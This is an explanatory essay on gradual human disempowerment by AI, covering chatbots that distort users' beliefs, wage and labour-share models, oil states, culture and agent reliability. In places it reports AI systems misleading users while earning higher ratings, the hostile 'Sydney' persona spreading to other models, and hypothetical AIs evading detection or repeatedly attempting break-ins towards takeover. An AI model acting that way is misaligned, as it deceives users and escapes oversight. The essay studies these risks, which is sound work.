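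By one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her values, or her actions conflict with those values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If she submits a comment that doesn't express her position, her action conflicts with her values even if she understands the plan.

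A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. Claude models rated each conversation's potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. In tests, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, although that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

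Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include 76,000 with this potential. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

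The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have taken actions that didn't reflect their values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. These figures probably understate the harm, because people don't always realise that something has gone wrong or return to tell the chatbot.

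Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They also became more common within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. New models may have contributed, but so may changes in who left ratings or how openly they talked about their problems.

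Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and users who didn't know they had been misled would have had no reason to complain. But ratings fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values.

Training a chatbot on such ratings could therefore encourage the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's preference model, a program that developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Although users apparently liked disempowering answers, choosing the answers that the model rated highly didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common.

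### Haven't people always delegated?

People have always relied on experts and officials whose work they can't fully check. A patient without a medical degree follows her doctor's advice, and a minister signs documents she has barely read. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference isn't necessarily disempowering. It depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her own best interest. Losing a skill can be harmless too, as when people with satellite navigation forget how to find their way by the stars.

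A minister who delegates work to a thousand officials gains a thousand people who might notice that something is wrong, refuse to take part or tell a journalist. Colleen Taylor's warnings failed, but a fully automated department would have had nobody in her position to give them. An AI system might also raise concerns if its developers had trained it to and its users wanted to hear them.

Human officials also tend to make different mistakes from one another, so one official's bad judgement affects only some cases. Robodebt applied the same mistake to everyone with an irregular income. Using a single rule can be an advantage once someone finds the problem, because changing it corrects every future decision.

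Second opinions may also become less useful. A patient who doubts her doctor can ask another doctor, who has also learned from treating patients. If AI systems do nearly all the diagnosing, the second opinion may come from a system with the same weaknesses as the first, and fewer people will have the experience to notice those weaknesses.

The comparison with experts works best where results are quick and easy to see. People can trust a surgeon because her patients recover, and they could judge an AI system by its results too. The comparison works less well for many decisions that organisations delegate. A bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid their loans, but it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid theirs.

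## What happens when institutions no longer need people

A loan officer who can no longer change her bank's decisions still has some influence over the bank. She can resign, its customers can move their savings, and the government that regulates it wants its citizens' votes and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues base most of their argument on this kind of dependence on people, which would weaken once AI could supply what people now provide.

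An institution's dependence on people doesn't always protect them. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers, who got almost nothing because the planters could force them to stay. Dependence gives people influence only if they can withhold what the institution needs. Institutions also look after some people they don't need. Rich countries pay pensions to millions who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote and partly because the workers who fund the pensions expect to grow old too. But the second reason would mostly disappear if hardly anyone worked.

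### Why wages could rise before they collapse

People supply the economy with labour, and they do most of its spending with the money they earn. The labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of companies, land and equipment. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and fuel, and its staff receive $60 of that, its labour share is 60%.

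Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to tasks the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to break this pattern because it could do the new tasks too. A calculator does arithmetic but needs a person who knows when arithmetic would help, while AI systems can increasingly do both.

Wages might rise for a while before they fall. A chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* shows a model economy in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages grow at first, then collapse before AI can do every task. The chart simplifies simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024).

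A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose machines can do ten times as much work as the whole human workforce, but only on tasks they have mastered. Every product needs all the tasks. Output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of work done on each task, a kind of average in which the scarcest tasks matter most. If machines can do a share β of the tasks and people do the rest, then

output = 1 / (β²/10 + (1 − β)²)

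The wage is what a little more human labour would add to output, which works out as output² × (1 − β)².

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, machines produce so much in the tasks they take over that human work becomes scarce by comparison, and wages rise. But people also crowd into the shrinking number of tasks left to them. Once machines can do more than about 70% of tasks, the crowding outweighs the scarcity and wages fall. From about 91%, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, so they earn only what a machine would earn for the same work. The formulas no longer apply beyond this point, and the wage stays at 1. Workers are then exactly as well off as they were at the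 start, although the economy is eleven times as large.

Relative disempowerment can therefore begin while wages still look good. In the example, workers earn more when machines can do 80% of tasks than when machines can do 50%, but their share of income is 38% instead of 91%.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation frees up workers faster than the economy builds the machines that would make their remaining work more valuable. Much therefore depends on how long some tasks remain too complex for machines, and workers can't tell from a period of rising wages which of these paths they are on.

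### The labour market in late 2026

The US labour share has never been lower, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It stayed between about 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). Another measure, which compares pay and benefits with gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers are likely to get less than half for 2026 as a whole, which hasn't happened in any other year since 1929. The two measures aren't directly comparable, partly because the second leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work.

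Most of the fall in the labour share came before language models were any good at office work, so something other than AI must explain most of it. The official series charted in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Gregory Daco, an economist cited in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), says that even the surprising recent gains in productivity predate AI. The official series also casts doubt on Kulveit and colleagues' description of the labour share as remarkably stable, though their figure of about 60% comes from a different dataset.

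Employment figures are a stronger hint of AI's influence. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The figures come from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo.

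The researchers found that the workers were missing mostly because companies had never hired them, not because of layoffs. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. We would expect this if AI were taking over junior office work, but the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of the gap. In any case, a trend from before 2020 is an uncertain guide to 2026.

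Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, Reuters reports. He saw signs that it was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors and evidence that it was creating jobs elsewhere. He thinks the labour share will depend partly on whether AI companies keep competing. Competition could make AI cheap enough for small businesses everywhere, but if a few companies dominate, they could keep most of the gains for their investors.

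Slow hiring can weaken workers even without layoffs. Irwin and Brown quote an essay by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents. He argues that people with several job offers can demand better wages and conditions. A graduate with no offers has little to bargain with, and her friends who have jobs will be more afraid of losing their jobs.

### Could people live off the machines?

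People could stop earning wages and still keep economic power if they owned the machines. Davidson (2025) raises this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument. Some people already own companies, shares and other capital, which would produce a large income in an automated economy, and they could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems didn't earn wages, all income would go to the people who own capital.

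Davidson also considers AI systems that do earn wages. Companies can copy an AI system quickly, so competition between the copies could push their wages down to the cost of running them. If AI wages stayed higher than that, governments could tax more than half of them and give the money to people. He doesn't see why competition would lead AI systems to own capital at all, since a person can compete by letting AI run her business unsupervised while still owning it.

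Davidson accepts that this could concentrate economic power in very few hands. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an essay that explains how wealth gaps could persist. If everyone has equally good AI investment advice, everyone earns the same rate of return. Someone with $1,000 and someone with $1 million both get richer, but the millionaire stays a thousand times as rich, and no job or start-up will let the poorer person catch up. Someone with nothing earns no return at all. The objection therefore applies much better to owners of capital than to people in general.

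Kulveit replied to Davidson that ownership and taxation both depend on the state. A share certificate is worth something only as long as a government enforces it, even in Britain or the United States, where property rights seem solid. Davidson answered that this is just as true today. But wages make that dependence less dangerous. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and loses $100,000 in savings has lost two years' pay and can start again. Someone who can't find work and lives on $50,000 a year from $1 million in investments is ruined if the government seizes those investments.

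Another reply was that many people can't buy the best investments. In August 2025, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice, because rules meant to protect small investors keep them out of most private companies. A stock-market listing removes that barrier, but early investors may have made most of the gains by then. Because the same rules would generally stop AI systems from investing too, they favour rich people over other people, which supports Davidson's prediction.

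Owning something also doesn't guarantee control over it. Kulveit's example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its predecessors collected customs for medieval kings, who had a lot of say in how the money was spent. The authority still collects money in the king's name, but he no longer decides how it is spent. Another commenter objected that kings noticed when they were losing this power. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. On that reading, the monarchy is a better analogy for a takeover by force than for a gradual loss of influence.

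### Landowners in the industrial revolution

Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes a case in which capital owners lost their dominance mostly peacefully. Before the industrial revolution, a small landowning class held most of the capital in nearly every society and usually dominated its politics. Factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, so landowners seemed well placed to own the new economy, but within one or two centuries they had become minor players in it.

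Millidge thinks this happened partly because a different kind of capital became valuable. Farmland gave modest, predictable returns. Factories were riskier but could grow much faster, so industrialists who started with little overtook families with huge estates. Many began with a small loan for one mill or mine and used its profits to build the next, without needing a landowner's money.

Landowners might have kept up by investing a little in everything. Index funds let people do something like this today, but they mostly hold large, established companies, and during an economic revolution most of the growth goes to new ones. Millidge points out that even now nobody can buy a stake in every start-up in Silicon Valley.

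Landowners also lost the ability to charge tenants as much as the tenants could afford. A lord knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of the surplus. He had no idea what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist, who did know, kept what it earned above the rent. Millidge expects people to have the same trouble in an economy of AI businesses that they don't understand.

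Millidge then argues that if existing owners fail to capture all new wealth, their share will shrink with every round of growth, even if they miss only 1% of it. How fast it shrinks depends heavily on how much they miss. If the economy doubles in each round and the original owners get 99% of the growth on their capital, they still own 95% of the economy after ten rounds, when it is about 1,000 times as large. If they get only half of the growth on their capital, their share falls to less than 6%, although they are 58 times as rich as before. Millidge thinks that existing owners in fast-growing economies probably capture less than half.

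But the industrialists who replaced the landowners were people. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, the leaked wealth has to go to AI systems that can keep it. Millidge assumes that such independent systems exist, though he acknowledges that companies have little economic reason to build them. If they don't exist, his history supports a prediction like Davidson's, in which some people replace others at the top.

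Politics also contributed to the landowners' decline. In Britain, Parliament gave many more men the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and introduced a heavy tax on inherited estates in 1894. Industrial workers had become too numerous, organised and necessary for landowners to ignore for ever. If AI did the work, people without capital would have to challenge the owners of capital without the bargaining power that came from being needed as workers.

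Millidge's last point holds even if AI owns nothing. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and an investor with a tiny stake in each of 5,000 companies has little reason to study any of them. If AI ran the companies and worked faster than any shareholder could follow, people might lose practical control long before they lost ownership.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

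If people's income came from property or benefits, they would depend on the state more than they do now. The state might also depend less on people, who now supply its money, its armed force and the daily work of running it.

In the United States, income taxes on individuals and payroll taxes brought in about 84% of federal revenue in 2024. A government that depends on its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and employed. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive because they had to bargain with their populations for taxes and soldiers. They also suggest that the need for educated workers helped to turn dictatorships in South Korea and Taiwan into democracies two generations later. If most tax revenue came from AI companies' profits, a government would have more reason to support those companies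 and less reason to support schools.

A government that depends on its people doesn't always serve them well, even when it builds schools. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts to teach obedience.

Soldiers and police limit what a government can do because they can refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A government also can't treat the families and neighbours of its own police too badly. Autonomous weapons have no families, and automated surveillance needs fewer officers who might ignore what they see. Kulveit and colleagues argue that protest and revolution would threaten governments less, so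 governments would have less reason to make concessions.

Clerks, judges and inspectors have some of the same power, because they use their own judgement when they apply the law and can object, as Colleen Taylor did to Robodebt. A government might well prefer AI in these jobs, since AI wouldn't take bribes or build up a personal following. Citizens would benefit from that honesty, but they might lose the protection of officials who can object.

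Rights can outlast the need that produced them. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It stopped drafting people two years later, but 18-year-olds can still vote. Taking away a right is harder than refusing to grant it, at least while courts, parties and voters can defend it. The dependence argument is therefore more worrying over generations than over a few elections.

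### What oil states show

The closest real examples of governments that don't need their citizens' money are rentier states, which get much of their income from outside sources, usually by selling oil. This income lets them keep taxes low and buy the loyalty of important groups, such as the army. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether relying on such income makes a country less democratic.

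In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Ross found tentative support for three explanations: low taxes and generous public spending reduced people's demands for accountability, oil money paid for stronger security forces, and oil wealth didn't bring the education and specialised jobs that help people organise.

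Such comparisons can mislead. A country with weak institutions may fail to develop other industries and end up both undemocratic and dependent on oil, even though oil didn't cause its politics. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data from as early as 1800. They found that countries didn't become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and in many tests they became slightly more democratic.

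Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long history hides a change in the 1970s. Foreign companies had taken much of the profit from oil until governments in producing countries seized control of the industry. They found that oil made it harder for dictatorships to become democracies only after these takeovers. Anar Ahmadov combined the results of 29 studies in *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014) and found an overall negative link between oil and democracy that varied a lot by region.

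Oil may even help democracy in some places. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that rich elites often resist democracy because they fear a poor majority will tax them. When oil pays for public services, the rich have less reason to fear such taxes. AI profits might have a similar effect if the government could tax them without also taxing anyone's existing wealth.

A country's starting point seems to matter a great deal. Norway had been a democracy for decades before companies found large amounts of oil off its coast in 1969, and it still is one. Princeton University describes a model with two long-run outcomes for resource-rich regions: a resource-dependent economy with weak institutions, or a varied economy with strong ones. Regions with more education and social trust before extraction begins are much more likely to reach the better outcome. But a shock such as a fall in commodity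 prices can push even a successful region into dependence, and the region may not recover when conditions improve.

This research gives the dependence argument moderate support. If Andersen and Ross are right, a dictator can stay in power more easily when the government doesn't depend on its citizens' money. The evidence that such independence destroys established democracies is much weaker, and apart from China, most of the countries likely to earn the first large profits from AI are established democracies.

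The analogy could also understate the danger, because rentier states still need people to guard prisons and write laws, and AI might do both. But people's usefulness is a poor guide to how well rentier states treat them. More than nine in ten workers in Qatar are foreigners, and they have few rights. Qatari citizens, whose labour the economy hardly needs, receive free health care and pay no income tax, but have little say in how the country is run. Citizenship and family ties can evidently still bring people benefits when the state doesn't need their work, though not necessarily political influence.

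### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the resource curse to companies as well as states. A rentier state has little to gain from investing in its people because its revenue comes from natural resources. Companies and governments that get their revenue from AI would face similar incentives.

Drago and Laine think the stakes would be higher than with oil because AI could replace people throughout the economy. An engineer in an oil state can still earn a living by designing bridges, and one in a neighbouring country without oil is unaffected. If AI could do nearly all jobs more cheaply, people would have few other industries or countries in which to find work.

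*The Intelligence Curse* contrasts Norway, which managed its oil well, with the Congo, which suffered from its minerals. A commenter on the LessWrong version argued that these countries differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference. The commenter also found it implausible that AI would become good enough to do every job but stop improving before it became dangerous, leaving a few people in stable control of it. This is a fair challenge to the idea of a lasting society of AI owners and unneeded citizens. But the incentives could still do harm while they lasted, since a government could neglect a whole generation's education in that time.

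### Why ruinous ideas used to die out

Culture has always needed people to make it, pass it on and pay attention to it. Kulveit and colleagues describe it in evolutionary terms. Songs, recipes, customs and beliefs compete for people's attention, and the ones people copy most survive. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit fear or vanity.

An idea that badly harmed its followers used to limit its own spread. The Shakers, a Christian group that flourished in the United States in the 19th century, required all members to be celibate. They had several thousand members at their height but could replace those who died only by adopting children or winning converts, and only a handful remain. Suppose a belief gains 2% more followers each year through persuasion and loses 3% because its followers die young or have no children. Its following shrinks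 by about 1% a year and halves in about 70 years, which leaves fewer people to spread it.

This limit mainly rules out ideas that destroy the groups that hold them, so harmful customs can still last. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, which caused lifelong pain but didn't stop their communities from surviving.

AI could remove even this limit, because ideas could spread without living followers. If automated accounts did the persuading in the example, the belief would keep gaining converts at the same rate no matter how many followers died. AI could also test new messages much faster than people learn to resist them. Societies took many years to recognise the risks of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds. AI systems might also favour ideas that are easy for them to process and repeat, regardless of how those ideas affect people.

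Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign that behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through public text in the case of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts online and newspapers wrote about them, and developers then trained later models on text that included this material. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. But it was still mostly people who spread Sydney, because they found it fascinating, and companies now usually adjust their chatbots to suppress the persona.

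Davidson agrees that culture becomes riskier once the economy no longer needs people to be productive, or even alive. However, he expects people to keep control of culture as its audience. If people have most of the money, AI systems will have to make what they want. If AI content makes some people miserable, others will see them doing badly and copy those who are thriving instead. An ideology that called for human extinction would also have to overcome people's strong instinct to survive.

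Kulveit replied that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture shapes them. He pointed to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing Americans on the social network X. The people who run them have almost no economic power, yet they affect what Elon Musk thinks, and he is more than ten million times as rich. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, and so would still control this influence. That helps only if the owners want something better than attention. A company that earns money from clicks will have its AI produce whatever gets clicked, as many publishers already do with human writers.

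Another commenter compared AI with the writers of 18th-century France. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, although his ideas threatened it, because few writers on its own side were as witty. It might have preferred equally witty flattery if that had been available. AI could end this shortage of wit. Even if groups that favour people paid for only 1% of AI-made content, that 1% might be about as engaging as the rest, and readers could choose the message they liked better. This is a reason to doubt that whoever produces the most culture will win. However, readers would need to be able to find that 1%, and for many of them an AI system would be choosing what to show.

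## How far this could go if language models plan badly

An institution needs people for any task that AI can't do, however little it cares about them. For several years planning looked like such a task. In 2024 the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that large language models (LLMs) can suggest plausible plans but can't reliably check whether they work, so other software has to. If that were still true, most accounts of gradual disempowerment would be much weaker, because they assume that AI can plan its work well.

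### Planning and long tasks in late 2026

Researchers often test planning with puzzles whose rules are completely written down. The model gets a list of objects, the actions it may take, a starting position and a goal. If a truck in Paris has to deliver a package to London, a valid plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new puzzles of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks to stack, and used a separate program to check every plan. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, solved none. GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 245. The best conventional planner, a program built only for such puzzles, solved 234. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps.

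Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string, in case the models were relying on familiar words such as "truck" and "drive". GPT-5 then solved only 152 puzzles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. Gemini often recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure, so it may have remembered something useful about them. On the four kinds it never recognised, it solved 134 puzzles, down from 141 with the original names. The claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date, at least for puzzles with complete rules.

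Most paid work doesn't come with complete rules. The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge AI agents' work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, though people still did better on most of the projects.

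People also still direct much of the work at the companies that build AI. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Company rules may have required some of this involvement even where the AI didn't need help. Google also found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But a month later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

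In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 leading models on 45 AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. Each task starts from a working solution, and the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the agent closes. An agent that improves a solution from 11% of problems right to 74% scores 71%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%. On pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Perfection may be out of reach for human researchers too, so these low scores don't measure how far the models are behind people.

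Anyone who expects language models to stay bad at planning has to explain why this progress would stop. Supposing that it does is still useful, because it separates the dangers that depend on planning from those that don't. In the scenario considered here, models keep getting better at short tasks but never learn to pursue a goal for months or to overcome people's resistance.

### How organisations could work around weak planning

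An agent that makes occasional mistakes will usually fail at a long job if a single mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step job only 37% of the time.

Suppose somebody divides the job into ten blocks of ten steps, checks each block before the next one starts, and gives the agent a second try at any block that fails. Each block then succeeds about 99.1% of the time, and the whole job succeeds 91% of the time. Allowing a third try raises the success rate for the whole job to 99%. The agent doesn't need to plan any better than before, because somebody has divided the work for it.

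This calculation assumes that the check catches every mistake. Programmers can come close to that by running the code against its tests. Other work is harder to check. An insurer, for example, may discover an error only when it loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed.

Many companies already divide work in this way. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They focused on 86 systems in use or on trial. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

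In 16 of the 20 interviews, people had set the order of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It decides how to do each task but not their order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment where its changes had to pass strict tests.

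Even agents with this little freedom can save a lot of labour. In the survey, 72% of respondents said they used agents to reduce the hours people spent on tasks. Teams that were interviewed said that agents that took minutes to respond were still about ten times as fast as people. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their professional networks and at events for agent developers, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general. Agents have also improved a great deal since 2025.

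Ordinary software can also supply the plan. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) combined language models with PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems that conventional planners can solve. On an older set of puzzles called PlanBench, this raised the average success rate of GPT-5-mini, a small model, from 76.6% to 91.6%. It made no real difference to Gemini-3-flash, which already solved about 97% without help. Conventional planners also need little computing power. The ones Corrêa and colleagues tested used a single processor core and typically took seconds. But they can only plan for situations that a person or model has described correctly.

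Some harms don't require planning. A shop that keeps whichever advertisements sell best can end up with mostly false ones. In the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used a fixed rule about income to pursue hundreds of thousands of people for alleged debts.

### Unreliable agents and slow handovers

The philosopher Gus Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the unreliability of today's agents protects people from a sudden AI takeover but makes a slower loss of control more likely. Unreliability is broader than bad planning, since an agent may be able to make a good plan one day and fail to make it again the next.

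An agent's success rate may not show how reliable it is over repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, but only a 41% chance of succeeding all four times. Skorburg cites a test that used real tax work, in which the best models succeeded on 78% of single attempts but got all five attempts right in only 29% of cases. That is what we would expect if every attempt at every task had an independent 78% chance of success, since 0.78⁵ is about 0.29. If the models had always failed on the same difficult returns, they would have scored 78% on both measures, and an accountant could have learned which returns to do herself.

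Skorburg relies mainly on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

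Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, rising moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Newer models estimated their own chances of success more accurately, and the newest broke the airline's rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation.

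Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. An agent that succeeds in one run out of five scores 0.36, the same as one that succeeds in four out of five, though a company would find the latter far more useful. Agents could therefore have become more dependable in the everyday sense even though their consistency scores stayed flat. The tests also covered only two kinds of work and none of the leading models of late 2026.

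Skorburg argues that a takeover is unlikely because every route to one requires an AI to perform well for a long time while people try to stop it. In one of his scenarios, an AI runs a criminal enterprise for months or years without getting caught. If it had a 1% chance of exposing itself each day, it would have less than a 3% chance of lasting a year.

Unreliability gives much less protection when an AI can fail repeatedly without consequences. An AI that breaks into a computer on only 10% of its attempts has an 88% chance of getting in at least once in 20 attempts, provided nobody notices the failures and responds. Skorburg partly accepts this. He thinks AI-assisted cyberattacks, or unreliable agents connected to weapons and infrastructure, will probably cause a catastrophe from which humanity could recover, but he considers extinction very unlikely.

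Skorburg is more worried about how organisations will make AI reliable. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, began in suburban Phoenix, where the weather is sunny and the new roads form a grid. Its cars were reliable enough for those streets, and driving there gave Waymo the data to improve the cars. By June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Waymo looked for streets that suited its cars, but other organisations may change their work to suit AI, and Skorburg fears that they won't easily be able to change it back. He sees this as an example of what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk.

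Ports went through something similar in the 1960s and 1970s. Gangs of dockers used to pack sacks, barrels and crates into ships' holds by hand. This took a good deal of judgement, which cranes didn't have, so shipping companies put the cargo into standard steel boxes that any crane could lift. Ships, lorries and warehouses changed to fit the boxes, and most dockers lost their jobs, along with their power to stop a country's trade by going on strike. All this happened without cranes becoming able to plan, and today no port could go back to loose cargo on its own.

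If a model misreads doctors' notes, a hospital might replace the notes with a form of 40 tick boxes that the model processes almost perfectly. A doctor whose patient doesn't fit the boxes would have nowhere to explain why. After ten years, going back to written notes would take new software, more staff and doctors who still knew how to write a useful note.

The evidence is better for the protective half of Skorburg's argument than for the slow half. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of respondents who described their evaluation methods relied on people to check their agents' work. Because the agents were unreliable, people stayed involved instead of handing the work over. The fixed sequences of tasks show that companies do arrange work to suit AI, but the study didn't follow any company long enough to learn whether it could reverse the change.

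Reliability also matters less when someone reviews the result. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. This is why programmers adopted AI so widely despite its mistakes. But reviewing takes time, and *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) describes human review as the next bottleneck in programming. A company that wants to go faster can either hire more reviewers or review less.

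### Could planning keep people in demand?

If AI did everything except plan, human planners might become more valuable than ever, because planning would be a bottleneck for the rest of production. A factory with a million robots would produce nothing useful until somebody decided what it should make. This is the best reason to think that weak planning by AI would protect people, and a simple model shows when it would.

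Let A be the amount of work AI does and H the amount of planning people do. Total output is

Y = [0.5 × A^r + 0.5 × H^r]^(1/r)

The number r measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At r = 1 they are interchangeable, so a company that loses an hour of planning can make up for it with an hour of AI work. Replacement gets harder as r falls. When r is below zero, the amount of the scarcer kind of work limits how high output can go, however much there is of the other.

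If each kind of work earns what a little more of it would add to output, people's share of total income is

H^r / (A^r + H^r)

Keep H at 1 and let A rise from 1 to 100.

| AI work | Output, r = −1 | People's share | People's income | Output, r = 0.5 | People's share | People's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 91% | 1.65 | 4.3 | 24% | 1.04 |
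| 100 | 2.0 | 99% | 1.96 | 30.3 | 9% | 2.75 |

When r is −1, people end up with 99% of all income, because AI work has become so plentiful that more of it adds almost nothing, while a little more planning would add a great deal. When r is 0.5, people's share falls to 9%.

People are nevertheless richer in the second case, with an income of 2.75 instead of 1.96, because the economy is about 15 times as large. But they lose bargaining power. If every planner went on strike, output would fall to zero when r is −1, but only from about 30 to 25 when r is 0.5. The owners of the AI could then probably wait until the planners gave up. This is relative disempowerment, and it would be easy to miss in a country where incomes had risen more than fivefold.

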